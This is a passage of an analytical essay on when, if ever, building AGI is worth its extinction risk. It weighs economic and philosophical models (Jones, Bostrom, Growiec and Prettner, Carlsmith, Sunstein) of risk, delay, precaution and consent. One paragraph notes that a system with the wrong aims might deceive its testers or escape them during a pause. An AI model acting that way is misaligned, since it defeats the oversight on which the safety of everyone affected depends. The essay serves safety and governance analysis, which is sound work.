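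Jones's second model is closer to a single choice between building and not building. The whole risk comes at once, when people first use the AI. If they survive, the economy grows faster permanently. Jones compares growth of 10 percent a year with an extreme case in which consumption immediately becomes infinite. He considers each with and without a halving of the death rate, which would raise life expectancy from 100 years to 200. The table gives the break-even risk in each case.

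| Coefficient of risk aversion | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 (logarithmic) | 35% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

With a coefficient of 2, even infinite wealth justifies only a 7.1 percent risk because it adds so little utility. People have 6 units of utility now and could never have more than 7. If they stayed at 6 forever without AI, infinite wealth would be worth a risk of one in seven, or about 14 percent. But Jones assumes that ordinary growth of 2 percent a year would continue without AI. After discounting, this growth would provide half of that extra unit, which halves the acceptable risk.

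If the coefficient is 1 or lower, utility has no upper limit, and infinite consumption is worth any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this conclusion unappealing and notes that economists mostly work with coefficients above 1. Anyone who uses logarithmic utility to defend a gamble with a 95 percent risk of extinction must also defend one with a 99.9 percent risk, if the gain in consumption is large enough.

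Longer lives change the answer much more than wealth does, because extra years don't lose value the way extra consumption does. Jones discounts the future for impatience and the chance of dying, at a combined 2 percent a year. Halving the death rate lowers this to 1.5 percent, which makes the same stream of utility worth a third more. That alone justifies a 25 percent risk of extinction, and the extra consumption adds only a few percentage points.

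Giving more weight to the distant future can raise or lower the acceptable risk. If AI brings infinite wealth but no longer lives, reducing the discount rate lowers the break-even risk from 7.1 to 3.1 percent for a coefficient of 2, because extinction would destroy a more valuable future. If AI also halves the death rate, reducing the discount rate raises the break-even risk from 30.4 to 91.2 percent. Jones gets 91.2 percent by choosing discount rates at which halving the death rate makes the future about eleven times as valuable. His model also keeps the birth rate constant while deaths fall, so the population grows faster forever. In a simpler example with a fixed number of births each year, no discounting and doubled life expectancy, the acceptable risk is 50 percent.

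In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal", the condition being mortality. If everyone alive today will die within about a century anyway, a technology that might cure ageing could be worth a high chance of dying sooner. Bostrom counts only the interests of people who already exist, and says that a final judgement would have to include other important factors. Extinction would also prevent every later generation from living, so a government that cares about those generations should accept much less risk than one that thinks only of its present citizens. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly finds that risks of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity as a whole, and that selfish people who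 value their own survival should accept more.

Jones treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population, since each person faces the same chance of dying either way. He acknowledges that many people consider extinction worse, which could justify lower limits than his.

### A much stricter answer

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, get a far lower figure for the same question. They assume AI raises growth to 30 percent a year, discount the future at 3 percent a year and use a risk-aversion coefficient of 1.5. Under these assumptions, a planner acting for humanity should build AGI only if the chance of immediate extinction is below 0.28 percent. Even the superforecasters' 0.38 percent would be too high. The limit falls to about one in 90,000 with a coefficient of 2 and rises to 45 percent with logarithmic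 utility.

The two analyses use similar equations, so most of the gap between their answers must come from their assumptions about life today. Growiec and Prettner measure consumption against the minimum that makes life worth living, and their results imply that people now consume roughly 47,000 times that minimum. At their preferred coefficient, people already have about 99.5 percent of the utility that any amount of consumption could give them, and a year of life is worth about 430 years' consumption. Jones values a year of life at six years' consumption, based on how Americans actually trade money against danger. His limits of a few percent are therefore better grounded than Growiec and Prettner's 0.28 percent, although both rule out accepting a 50 percent risk of extinction for wealth alone.

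Growiec and Prettner also consider extinction that is certain but delayed. In their main case, the planner should accept it if it comes no sooner than 196 years after AI takes over. This seemingly callous conclusion follows from the discount rate of 3 percent a year, which gives anything that happens after 196 years at most about 0.3 percent of the weight it would have now. Someone who thinks that people born in two centuries matter as much as people alive today should reject both the discount rate and the conclusion.

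Their version of success is also unusual, because an AI that cares about people runs the world for them. They argue that economic growth can explode only if AI takes over the important decisions, since slow human decision-making would otherwise hold the economy back. Someone who counts any permanent loss of human control as doom would call this outcome a failure and would have to settle for slower growth.

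### What it is worth paying to lower the risk

A government without rivals doesn't have to take the risk as it finds it. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, assumes that somebody will build advanced AI and asks what people should pay to make it safer. American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they decide on safety rules. Avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is therefore worth

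1% × $10,000,000 = $100,000

per person, which is more than the average American's share of a year's GDP, about $85,000. If the danger is spread over two decades, spending around 5 percent of GDP a year could be reasonable, depending on how much safety the money buys.

Jones compares this with Covid-19. The disease threatened to kill about 0.3 percent of Americans, and the United States gave up nearly 4 percent of its GDP as people cut back on economic activity to avoid it. Many AI experts believe the danger from AI over the next decade is at least as large. The comparison shows that people will make large sacrifices to avoid risks of this size, but Jones concedes that it doesn't show 4 percent was the right amount. The pandemic also ended much sooner than the danger from AI may.

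Jones's full model allows for safety spending that works badly. In the main case, AI has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone after ten years, no amount of money can remove more than half of that risk, and spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The best policy is then to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for the ten years, which lowers the risk only from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with risks of up to 2 percent and widely varying assumptions about how well spending works. The best amount averaged 8.1 percent of GDP, but in a third of the simulations it was zero, because the risk was tiny or money did little to reduce it.

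These figures leave out future generations, so a government can think a 1 percent risk justifies enormous precautions even if it cares only about people alive today. But the calculation doesn't work for risks like 50 percent. Officials base the value of a life on small risks, which people can afford to pay to reduce, and half of $10 million is far more than most people will ever have.

Growiec and Prettner estimate that even people with logarithmic utility, who tolerate the most risk in Jones's models, should give up 87.5 percent of their consumption every year to avoid a 10 percent chance of immediate extinction. The sacrifice is smaller than it appears because they assume growth of 30 percent a year. At that rate, consumption rises eightfold in about seven years, so giving up seven eighths of it would leave people about seven years behind where they would otherwise have been. By the same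 reasoning, it is hard to defend rushing ahead with a dangerous system when a few years' work could make it safer.

### A universe full of value

Faster growth and longer lives benefit people on Earth, but a defender of building AGI at a 95 percent risk of extinction can appeal to the much larger benefit of spreading to other stars. If aligned superintelligence would let civilisation do this and support a million good lives for every one lived without it, *W* is about a million times |*D*|, and the break-even risk is 99.9999 percent. At a 95 percent risk, the gamble's expected value is 50,000 times that of the future without AGI, because a 5 percent chance of a million is worth 50,000.

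The arithmetic is right, but it depends on several premises. One is that a million times as many good lives is a million times as good, with no ceiling and no discount for distance in time. Many people reject this, and a government that accepts it may have to sacrifice everyone now alive for a tiny chance of a still larger future. Another is that doom is no worse than losing the future people would otherwise have had on Earth. If an AI with the wrong aims might spread suffering across the same stars, |*D*| could be as large as *W*.

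The most important condition for taking the gamble is that humanity can't reach the stars without AGI. If people could get there more slowly without it, extinction would destroy that future too, and the huge number would appear in |*D*| as well as in *W*. Jones found the same effect when he reduced the discount rate without allowing for longer lives. The more the future mattered, the less risk was worth taking for wealth.

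Even if AGI is essential, nobody has to build it now. If the value of the great future, *V*, dwarfs everything else, then building now is worth (1 − *q*)*V*, where *q* is the present risk of extinction, and waiting is worth *rV*, where *r* is the chance that people eventually build AGI and succeed. Both values are proportional to *V*, so its size doesn't affect the choice, and waiting is better whenever *r* exceeds 1 − *q*. Someone who puts the present risk at 95 percent should therefore wait if the chance of eventual success is more than 5 percent, after allowing for the possibility that humanity destroys itself first or never tries.

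A short delay could greatly reduce the risk of catastrophe if safety research works. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models an AI developer that first puts all its computing power into safety research, then builds up its systems' abilities on the original schedule, up to a year late. This lowers the risk of catastrophe from 75 percent at full speed to 8 percent. The figures come from a scenario based on the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and the 8 percent assumes that safety research is reasonably productive, which nobody has measured. But someone who believes that the future could contain a million times as much value should care far more about that reduction in risk than about the lost year.

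The argument from a very large future is therefore a serious objection to giving up AGI forever. But it is a poor reason to build AGI while the risk of extinction is 95 percent, unless a delay would probably become permanent or a later attempt would be nearly as dangerous.

### How extreme the judgement has to be

If the chance of extinction is 50 percent, a government that must either build AGI or never build it should build only if it thinks an aligned AGI would at least double the value of the future. Wealth alone will not do this for people whose utility has a ceiling close to today's level, as it does in most of Jones's cases. Doubling healthy lifespans could, for someone who values distant years as much as near ones. A person can hold that view, and so favor building at these odds, without being reckless or confused, though many people would reject it.

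If the risk of extinction is 95 percent, the future has to become 20 times as valuable to justify the gamble. A person who expects to live another 40 years would need 800 years of equally good life in return. If future years are discounted at 1 percent a year, even that isn't enough, because an endless life is worth only about three times as much as the next 40 years. That justifies a risk of at most about 67 percent. A government that builds AGI at 95 percent therefore has to believe that life today is barely worth living compared with what AGI could provide, that humanity will almost certainly go extinct without it, or that a vast future depends on it and can't be reached any other way.

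The decision is still hard when the risk of extinction is low. At a 10 percent risk, success has to make the future only 11 percent more valuable to justify the gamble. By Jones's figures, for people with a risk-aversion coefficient of 2 or 3, a cure for many diseases would be worth that risk, but infinite wealth would not.

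## Building now compared with building later

A government that declines to build AGI this year can still build it in ten years. Even people who think AGI would almost certainly lead to doom rarely want to give it up forever. Yudkowsky and Soares propose a treaty with no end date, but Bostrom notes that they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay and with the help of genetically engineered geniuses. Most supporters of restraint are therefore choosing between building AGI now and building it later, when the risk may be lower.

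The break-even formula leaves out the option of building later. Suppose, as before, that a government has no rivals and can choose when to build. If it faces a 50 percent risk of extinction, it might be right to prefer building AGI to never building it, and still be foolish to build it this year if five years of research would reduce the risk to 20 percent.

### What a year's delay has to buy

Waiting a year makes sense if the fall in *q* over that year is worth more than the year costs. Let *V* be the value of success, counting doom as zero, and let *c* be the share of that value which a year's delay destroys. Building now is worth (1 − *q*)*V*. If the year lowers the risk by an amount *f*, building next year is worth (1 − *q* + *f*)(1 − *c*)*V*. When *c* is small, the second is larger if, to a close approximation,

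*f* > *c* × (1 − *q*)

The cost is multiplied by (1 − *q*) because a delay takes nothing from people whom the AI would have killed anyway.

For people now alive, the main drawback of waiting is that some of them will die before AGI can help them. Bostrom puts deaths at 170,000 a day. That is about 62 million a year, or 0.76 percent of a world population of roughly 8.2 billion. If a successful AI would have saved all of them, a year's delay at a 50 percent risk of doom loses an expected 31 million lives, because an AI built now would have had only a half chance of saving them. Lowering the risk of extinction by 0.38 of a percentage point also saves an expected 31 million lives, so the delay has to reduce the risk by at least that much to make up for the lives lost.

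| Risk now | Fall in risk that a year must buy | Fall as a share of the present risk |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.68 points | 6.8% |
| 50% | 0.38 points | 0.76% |
| 95% | 0.04 points | 0.04% |

The higher the risk of extinction, the smaller the share of it that a year of research has to remove to justify waiting. If the risk is 10 percent, the year has to remove a fifteenth of it, and people can reasonably doubt that it would. But someone who puts the risk at 95 percent and still wants to build now has to believe that another year of work would barely reduce it.

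These figures rest on several assumptions. If AI would save only half the people who die in a typical year, waiting would lose half as many lives. The calculation also counts the deaths of a 90-year-old and a child equally, which makes sense only if success would give both very long lives. Without a cure for ageing, many of the people who die during the delay would have gained only a few years. The calculation leaves out the other benefits that waiting would delay, as well as everyone not yet born.

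Judging a delay one year at a time can also mislead. If a research programme needs five years before it lowers the risk at all, each of the first four years seems wasted, even though the whole delay may be well worthwhile. At a 50 percent risk, a five-year delay would have to lower the risk by about 2 percentage points to be worthwhile.

### Bostrom's model

Bostrom's paper on timing asks what delay would be best for people who already exist. In the simplest version the choice is now or never. The average person has about 40 years left. Bostrom assumes that an aligned superintelligence would lower everyone's death rate to that of healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries, and someone who faced that rate forever would live about 1,400 years on average. Building at once therefore raises life expectancy if

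(1 − *q*) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any risk below about 97 percent. If AI added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33 percent.

He then lets the launch date vary. Before launch, 1 in 40 people (2.5 percent) dies each year. After a successful launch, 1 in 1,400 does. Safety research removes a fixed proportion of the remaining risk, *q*, each year. The expected loss from waiting another year is 2.5 percent times (1 − *q*). The gain is the fall in *q* plus the extra year of life, which people have even if the AI later kills them. The best time to launch is when the loss grows to equal the gain. If research removes 10 percent of the risk each year, that happens once the risk has fallen to about 19 percent. The table gives the best delay in several cases.

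| Share of the remaining risk removed each year | Risk now 5% | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 31.4 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

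This table has 31.4 years where the paper has 14.3, which is a misprint. A reader found it by recalculating the results, and Bostrom's formula gives 31.4. The delays are longest when the risk is high and research reduces it slowly, because faster research makes a long wait unnecessary and research that achieves nothing gives people no reason to wait.

Bostrom repeats the calculation with other preferences. If people discount the future at 3 percent a year, the benefit of a very long life shrinks and waiting becomes more attractive. At a 50 percent risk that falls by 1 percent a year, the best delay rises from nothing to 29 years. Bostrom then also assumes that life after AGI is twice as good and that people are somewhat averse to gambling with their lifespans. If research removes 10 percent of the risk each year, they should wait about 8 years when the risk starts at 50 percent and 14 years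 when it starts at 95 percent. In both cases, the chance that everyone dies is still above 20 percent at launch.

The assumed death rate has a large effect on these results. Bostrom's 2.5 percent a year is more than three times the 0.76 percent of people who actually die each year, because he assumes a constant rate based on 40 remaining years of life, while most people are young and unlikely to die soon. Using 0.76 percent in his formula raises the best delay from 9.4 years to about 20 for a 50 percent risk that falls by 10 percent a year. The lower rate is right for a delay of a year or two. Over several decades, the people now alive would grow old and die at a higher rate, so the right rate for long delays is somewhere between the two.

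Bostrom also considers *when* to pause. Before AGI exists, researchers can only guess what it will be like. Once they have it, they can study the system itself and use it to help with safety research, so he expects a burst of rapid progress followed by diminishing returns. In his main scenarios, research removes risk at a rate of 70 percent a year for about four months, then 25 percent a year for another year, which cuts the risk nearly in half within 16 months. The best pause then often lasts months or a few years, and in many cases it is better to reach AGI sooner so that the productive period starts earlier. Bostrom sums up this strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

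The length of the pause should also depend on what researchers find. In another version of the model, nobody knows at first whether the system's risk is 1 percent, 99 percent or something in between. Researchers test the system each time they have removed another fifth of the remaining risk, and its chance of failing the test equals its risk at the time. Launching early is justified if the system keeps passing, and waiting longer is justified if it keeps failing. Such tests can expose a very dangerous system but can't reliably distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent risk. They also help only if the people in charge are willing to act on a failure.

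A system with the wrong aims might deceive its testers, or escape from them, while they are still studying it. If that is likely, part of the risk begins when the system is built, whereas the case for a late pause depends on the danger beginning at launch. Hurrying to build the system would then mean accepting that part of the risk before the productive research has begun.

### Objections to the model

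Most critics object to how the model treats future people. When the paper appeared on the online forum LessWrong, the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit replied that ordinary people want things that a count of healthy years leaves out, such as happy lives for their children and a world that doesn't end. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum, argued that by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have risked everything for a slim chance of immortality, and that humanity would probably have died out long ago if they had.

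Bostrom answered that this view may be one part of a fuller morality, and that it is worth working out what each part implies. He added that people's concern for their children favours waiting, but their concern for ageing parents offsets this. He also said that governments spend far more on present citizens than on people who might live centuries from now. Habryka agreed that governments give future people less weight, but replied that this is very different from not caring about extinction so long as everyone now alive is happy.

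Habryka's distinction makes a large difference to the best delay, even if people's concern for future generations is fairly weak. Another commenter rebuilt Bostrom's model and supposed that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. If the risk of extinction starts at 20 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, the best delay for purely selfish people is eight months, and they can then expect to live about 1,120 years. People willing to accept 1,008 years would wait 11 years, by which time the risk would be about 6 percent, compared with about 19 percent after eight months.

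The same commenter pointed out that the simplest model treats a 97 percent chance that everyone dies as equivalent to killing 97 percent of people for certain so that the rest can live for 1,400 years. Nearly everyone would call the second choice monstrous. Bostrom replied that the 97 percent limit shows only when building AGI would raise life expectancy, and that calling such a risk "acceptable" would be highly misleading. He also thinks there may be moral reasons to distinguish killing people by lottery from allowing a technology to go ahead. His reply is fair, but it means that anyone who cites the limit as a reason to build AGI needs a moral argument that the model doesn't contain.

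In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Haggstrom doubts that the model describes what living people want, even for themselves. He suspects that most people would find it absurd to accept even a 1 percent risk of an AI apocalypse for a chance of living to 1,000, but he cites no survey. He also objects that Bostrom can disown any reckless conclusion by saying that he was only exploring one viewpoint, and argues that Bostrom is responsible for publishing this half of the analysis first.

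Kulveit had likewise predicted that people would quote the paper as a general case for speed, and Bostrom conceded that this was plausible. It happened within days, when Clark (2026), one of Anthropic's founders, headed his summary of the paper in his newsletter *Import AI 445* "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it", although he added in a second line that a pause might make sense at the very end. Bostrom explicitly declines in the paper to recommend any policy.

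Several readers asked why the paper considers so few other routes to a longer life. If ordinary medicine could slow ageing, people could wait longer for safer AI. Bostrom agrees. In one scenario in his model, with a 50 percent risk, the best pause lengthens from 1.3 to 6.3 years if the death rate falls to 1 in 1,400 before launch. But he doesn't estimate how likely such a breakthrough is, and says only that progress has been slow so far. He also writes that if people somehow became safe both individually and collectively, even a view that counts only existing people would favour a much slower and more cautious pace.

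### The safety range and the capability frontier

All of Bostrom's delays depend on how fast the risk falls while people wait, and he has to assume that rate. In *Paths and waystations in AI safety* (2025), Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, uses two quantities to think about what determines it. The *capability frontier* is how capable the most advanced AI systems are. The *safety range* is the range of capability levels that people know how to develop safely. Developers are safe until the frontier moves outside that range.

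Three things can keep the frontier of AI capabilities within the range that developers can handle safely. *Safety progress* extends that range, for example by giving researchers better control over an AI's motives or by limiting its opportunities to do harm. *Risk evaluation* is how people find out where the range ends. *Capability restraint*, the subject of Carlsmith's *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, means holding the frontier back when the range has not kept up. Restraint depends on risk evaluation, because developers who don't know where the range ends won't know when to stop.

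An invented scale of capability shows how restraint could help. Suppose the frontier stands at 40 and rises by 10 points a year, while the safety range reaches 50 and grows by 6 points a year. The frontier leaves the range after two and a half years, when both are at 65. If developers work at half speed, whether the frontier still leaves the range depends on how much safety research slows down too.

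| | Frontier rises each year by | Safety range grows each year by | Frontier leaves the range | Capability at that point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 10 | 6 | After 2.5 years | 65 |
| Half speed, safety research unaffected | 5 | 6 | Never | None |
| Half speed, safety research slows by a third | 5 | 4 | After 10 years | 90 |
| Half speed, safety research slows by half | 5 | 3 | After 5 years | 65 |

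If safety research slows by the same proportion as everything else, developers reach danger at the same level of capability, only later. If it slows by less, they can safely build more powerful systems than they could have at full speed. The argument for slowing down is therefore that researchers would do more safety work *at each level of capability*, which is a stronger claim than that they would have more time.

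Some safety work takes time no matter what AI can do. People have to train as researchers, run long experiments, check one another's results and write rules based on what they find. Slower development gives them more time to do this with each generation of systems, and more time to notice a failure in a weak system before a stronger one repeats it.

### Whether safety research needs more capable AI

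The main reply is that progress in safety depends on progress in capability. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, give two reasons for this. First, researchers need powerful systems to study, because a method that controls a weak system may fail on one that is better than people at planning or deception. Second, capable systems could do much of the safety research. OpenAI once planned to build a roughly human-level automated researcher and use it to align more powerful AI. Google DeepMind also expects future systems to help people oversee AI.

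AI companies have often made this argument. *The Checklist*, an early safety plan written from Anthropic's point of view, holds that the company's safety work "depends in large part on our access to frontier technology". This is plausible for a single company, because a company that falls behind may be left studying systems that no longer matter. The argument is much weaker for a government without rivals, because wherever it stops, the systems it has already built are the frontier, and its researchers can study them for as long as they like.

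Both reasons are better arguments against stopping too early than against stopping at all. If researchers paused with only weak systems, they might run out of things to learn from them. Pausing just inside the safety range would give researchers the strongest AI they could safely study and use, and they could keep extending the range while frontier capabilities stayed fixed. Carlsmith counts both a global pause and automated safety researchers among worthwhile intermediate goals, and the two are compatible because a pause could give the automated researchers time to work.

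Finding the right place to stop is much harder. The systems most useful for safety research are likely to be close to the most dangerous ones, since both need planning, programming and a good understanding of how AI works. A government that continues development to get a slightly better research assistant might build something it can't control. If the government is very unsure where the safe range ends, it has reason to stop well short of its best guess and accept slower research, because the harm from overshooting could be permanent.

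No experiment has shown how much a year's pause would reduce the risk, and people's guesses differ by far more than the reduction needed to justify one. If the risk of extinction is 50 percent, a year's pause that removed even 2 percent of that risk would benefit people now alive more than the delay would harm them. The pause would fall short of that only if safety research depended almost entirely on frontier systems. If the risk is 10 percent, the pause would have to remove about 7 percent of it, and even a partial slowdown in research could make waiting do more harm than good.

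### What builds up during a pause

A pause in training AI would not necessarily stop people from making better chips or inventing more efficient methods. If the computing power available for AI doubled every year, a five-year pause would end with 32 times as much as when it began. Developers could then advance within months through levels of capability that they would otherwise have had years to study. Bostrom warns that such a jump could be riskier than steady progress. In the worst case, the pause would last until dangerous AI could run on ordinary consumer hardware, and no government could control who built it.

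One commenter on his paper replied that a proper pause would also cover chips and research methods, and would end only when people agreed it was safe to continue. A government without rivals could also release the stored computing power in stages. These measures would address the sudden leap only if the government kept control after the pause ended. Hardware in millions of homes is much harder to ration than hardware in a few large data centres, so a long pause would probably have to limit chip production from the start.

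Waiting also leaves people exposed to dangers that an aligned AI might have prevented, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics. The yearly chance of such a catastrophe adds to the loss from delay. If there is a 1 percent chance each year of a disaster that would kill everyone, and AI would have prevented it, a year's delay loses 1.76 percent of the value of success instead of 0.76 percent. At a 50 percent risk from AI, the year must then lower that risk by about 0.9 percentage points to justify the delay, up from 0.38. If the yearly chance of disaster is 0.1 percent, the required reduction is only 0.43 percentage points.

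These other dangers matter most to someone who cares above all about humanity's long-term survival. On that view, individual deaths during a delay don't count as a loss of the future, because humanity carries on. The only drawback of waiting is that humanity might perish in the meantime. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* weighs improvements in AI safety against this background danger. With a 50 percent risk from AI and a 0.1 percent yearly risk from everything else, waiting another year is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from AI by 0.05 percentage points. People now alive, considering only their own interests, should require a reduction more than seven times as large.

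It is also unclear how much protection people would lose if AGI were delayed. AI just short of AGI might make engineered viruses and wars more likely, and Bostrom thinks death rates around that time are more likely to rise than to fall. A pause that began then would prolong a dangerous period, which is one reason he would keep it short. An earlier pause would avoid some of those dangers, but researchers would have weaker systems to study.

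Finally, a temporary pause might become permanent. Bostrom suggests that the people in charge could always be healthy enough to prefer waiting a few more decades, and that their successors could make the same choice for the same reason. Suppose someone cares only about reaching a future with aligned AGI, and a pause has a 10 percent chance of never ending. If the present risk is 50 percent, the pause has to lower it to about 44 percent to be worthwhile, whereas a present risk of 95 percent only has to fall to about 94.4 percent.

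## Precaution and consent as grounds for restraint

Some people oppose building AGI for reasons other than expected value. One group thinks nobody knows the probabilities well enough to use them, so a government should make sure the worst outcome can't happen. Another thinks a government has no right to gamble with people's lives without their consent, even at favourable odds.

### Avoiding the worst outcome

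Suppose a person has to choose between option A, which gives them either $100 or a bullet, and option B, which gives them either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Nobody can say how likely any of these outcomes is. Most people would choose B, because its worst outcome is so much better. *‘We simply do not know’*, an essay by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein on making decisions without probabilities, takes this example from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner. Choosing the option with the least bad worst outcome is called maximin.

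Maximin is a poor rule for everyday life, since a person who always followed it would never cross a road. Gardiner therefore limits it to cases that meet certain conditions, which he adapts from the political philosopher John Rawls. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* lists four:

1. Nobody can know the probabilities of the outcomes, or any estimates are extremely insecure.
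2. The decision-makers care relatively little about what they might gain above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
3. The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes.
4. The outcomes are realistic, so only credible threats count.

When all four conditions hold, Gardiner thinks a government should avoid the worst outcome. He calls this the Rawlsian core precautionary principle and compares it to buying insurance.

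### Whether AGI meets the conditions

Extinction is unacceptable on almost any view. The probability that AI will cause it is also uncertain, with estimates ranging from 0.38 percent to near-certainty. Sunstein notes that people sometimes know only that a probability lies within some range, and he regards a range of 1 to 99 percent as close to knowing nothing.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the estimates are too unreliable to guide policy. In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, the law professor Tokson (2024) replies that governments have long regulated dangers they could not quantify, and that uncertainty about a serious risk of catastrophe is a reason to use maximin. He also argues that the experts' estimates have a real basis, because people can study how earlier AI systems went wrong and how more capable species drove others extinct. This second reply weakens the first,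 because the better the estimates are, the less reason a government has to set them aside and use maximin. Tokson's example of a good early law, California's proposed SB 1047, would have required only basic safety measures from developers of the most advanced systems, and it would take a much longer argument to justify a ban using maximin.

Someone who is confident that the risk is 95 percent can't appeal to Gardiner's principle, because they claim to know the probability. They can still argue for caution from risk avoidance, which means giving extra weight to bad outcomes even when their probabilities are known. The abstract of *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes this from pessimism about unknown probabilities. Suppose that a government squares the probability of success when weighing the outcomes, so that a 50 percent chance counts as 25 percent. To justify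 building AGI at a 50 percent risk of doom, success would then have to be three times as good as doom is bad, instead of equally good. At a 95 percent risk, the requirement rises from 19 times to 399 times. At 10 percent, it rises from one ninth to a little under a quarter, so even a strongly risk-averse government might build AGI at those odds.

Whether the threat is realistic is more open to dispute. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio points out in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* that nobody knows how to make an AGI behave as its developers intend, so he thinks people who see nothing to worry about should have to produce very strong evidence. A sceptic can answer that advocates of precaution have found other threats credible too. Gardiner thought genetically modified crops were a good case for his principle, and the philosopher Jon Elster made a similar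 argument about nuclear power. Sunstein notes that both examples now look badly out of date. Strict rules on modified crops could also have deprived very poor people of cheap food.

The philosopher Daniel Steel examined the history of such mistakes and, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, found many cases like asbestos, in which governments ignored early warnings and people suffered for decades. In the supposed cases of excessive precaution, governments had often imposed no rules, or mild ones that were easy to reverse, such as a warning label on products containing the sweetener saccharin. This history is a good reason to act on early warnings about AI, but it is weaker evidence for banning AGI, which would mean giving up far more than a warning label does.

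### How much people would give up

The hardest of Gardiner's conditions to meet is that people care little about the gains they give up. Sunstein thinks that eliminating the worst outcomes from AI would mean losing "extraordinary gains in terms of money, health, safety and more". He also points out that the condition could make the principle trivial, because people hardly need a philosophical argument for removing a possible catastrophe when they would lose almost nothing by doing so.

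Whether AGI meets this condition depends on which gain people have in mind. In most of Jones's models, people would lose fairly little by forgoing even infinite wealth, but a great deal by forgoing much longer lives. The length of the restraint also matters. Bengio suggests that it may be worth finding the cure for cancer "a bit later" to find it safely. A healthy 30-year-old may agree, but someone who already has cancer might die because of the delay.

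A different rule, called minimax regret, takes these losses into account. An option's regret is how much worse it would turn out than the best option available. A government works out each option's regret in every possible scenario, then picks the option whose largest regret is smallest. Refusing to build AGI loses *W*, the value of success, if AGI would have stayed under control, while building it loses |*D*| if it ends in doom. The rule therefore favours restraint whenever |*D*| is larger than *W*. Treating the two outcomes as equally likely gives the same answer, although minimax regret uses no probabilities. The rule wouldn't persuade someone who expects AGI to fill the galaxy with good lives to support restraint, because that person thinks *W* is far larger than |*D*|.

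Sunstein proposes a rough comparison in place of Gardiner's strict condition. He thinks maximin makes most sense for a government when one option's worst outcome is far worse than the others', the options' possible gains don't differ hugely, and avoiding the danger wouldn't cause extremely large losses. A pause of a few years fits this description much better than giving up AGI forever.

### When refusing is dangerous too

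Sunstein (2003) made the now-standard objection to precaution in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*. A strong precautionary principle requires regulation of anything that might cause serious harm, even without proof. But regulation and doing nothing might also cause serious harm, so the principle forbids every option and gives no guidance.

Maximin is the rule of choosing the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. Taken literally, it gives no reason to prefer either building AGI or refusing to build it, because humanity could also destroy itself without AGI, so extinction is the worst possible outcome of both choices.

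One reply is that precaution should apply only to severe threats with some evidence behind them. Steel adds a consistency test, which a version of the principle passes only if it doesn't also forbid the precaution it recommends. If any conceivable route to extinction triggers the principle, it forbids both building AGI and refusing to build it, so it fails the test. The standard of evidence must therefore be high enough that the principle forbids only one of them. Leading AI researchers think that AGI could kill everyone, and can describe how. To meet the same standard, the case against refusing would need evidence that some other danger is likely to kill everyone and that only AGI could prevent it. Nuclear war and pandemics are credible threats, but they are less likely to kill everyone, and governments can reduce both dangers without AGI.

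The reply is weaker if unacceptable outcomes include more than extinction. A person who also counts a war that kills a billion people, or permanent rule by a dictator, may find credible catastrophes both in building AGI and in not building it. Gardiner's principle then gives no guidance, and that person has to compare probabilities.

Restraint also has the advantage of being reversible, unlike extinction. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that decision-makers who expect to learn more should place extra value on options they can later undo. This argument supports a pause more than a permanent ban, and it assumes that a government will learn something while it waits.

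In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006), Sunstein defends precautions against worst-case scenarios, partly because politicians tend to put off measures that cost money now and bring benefits much later. In *Maximin* (2020), he calls the maximin rule a "terrible idea" for regulation in general, but makes exceptions, including one for very bad outcomes that are not improbable. In that case, ordinary cost-benefit analysis may recommend the same thing. Precaution therefore adds most to the case against building AGI for people who find extinction from AI credible but distrust every estimate of its probability.

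### Risks that people have not accepted

Bostrom compared building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. A surgeon may perform an operation with a 50 percent chance of death if the patient consents, but not if the patient refuses, even if the operation would increase the patient's life expectancy. AGI would put the lives of eight billion people at risk, and nobody has asked for their consent.

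The argument from consent is that it is wrong to impose a sizeable risk of death on people who have not agreed to it, even if they would benefit on average. The argument has to allow small risks, because a rule against imposing any risk would forbid ordinary activities like driving, which endangers pedestrians, and flying, which endangers people on the ground.

Expected value calculations don't account for consent. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson criticises ordinary risk management for adding up costs and benefits without regard to who bears them or whether people took the risk willingly. Simon Caney makes a related complaint about climate change, where the people who benefit from taking the risk are mostly not the ones who would suffer. AGI differs in that its developers would die along with everyone else. But they and their investors would receive an unusually large share of the profits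 if it succeeded, and they can choose whether to take part.

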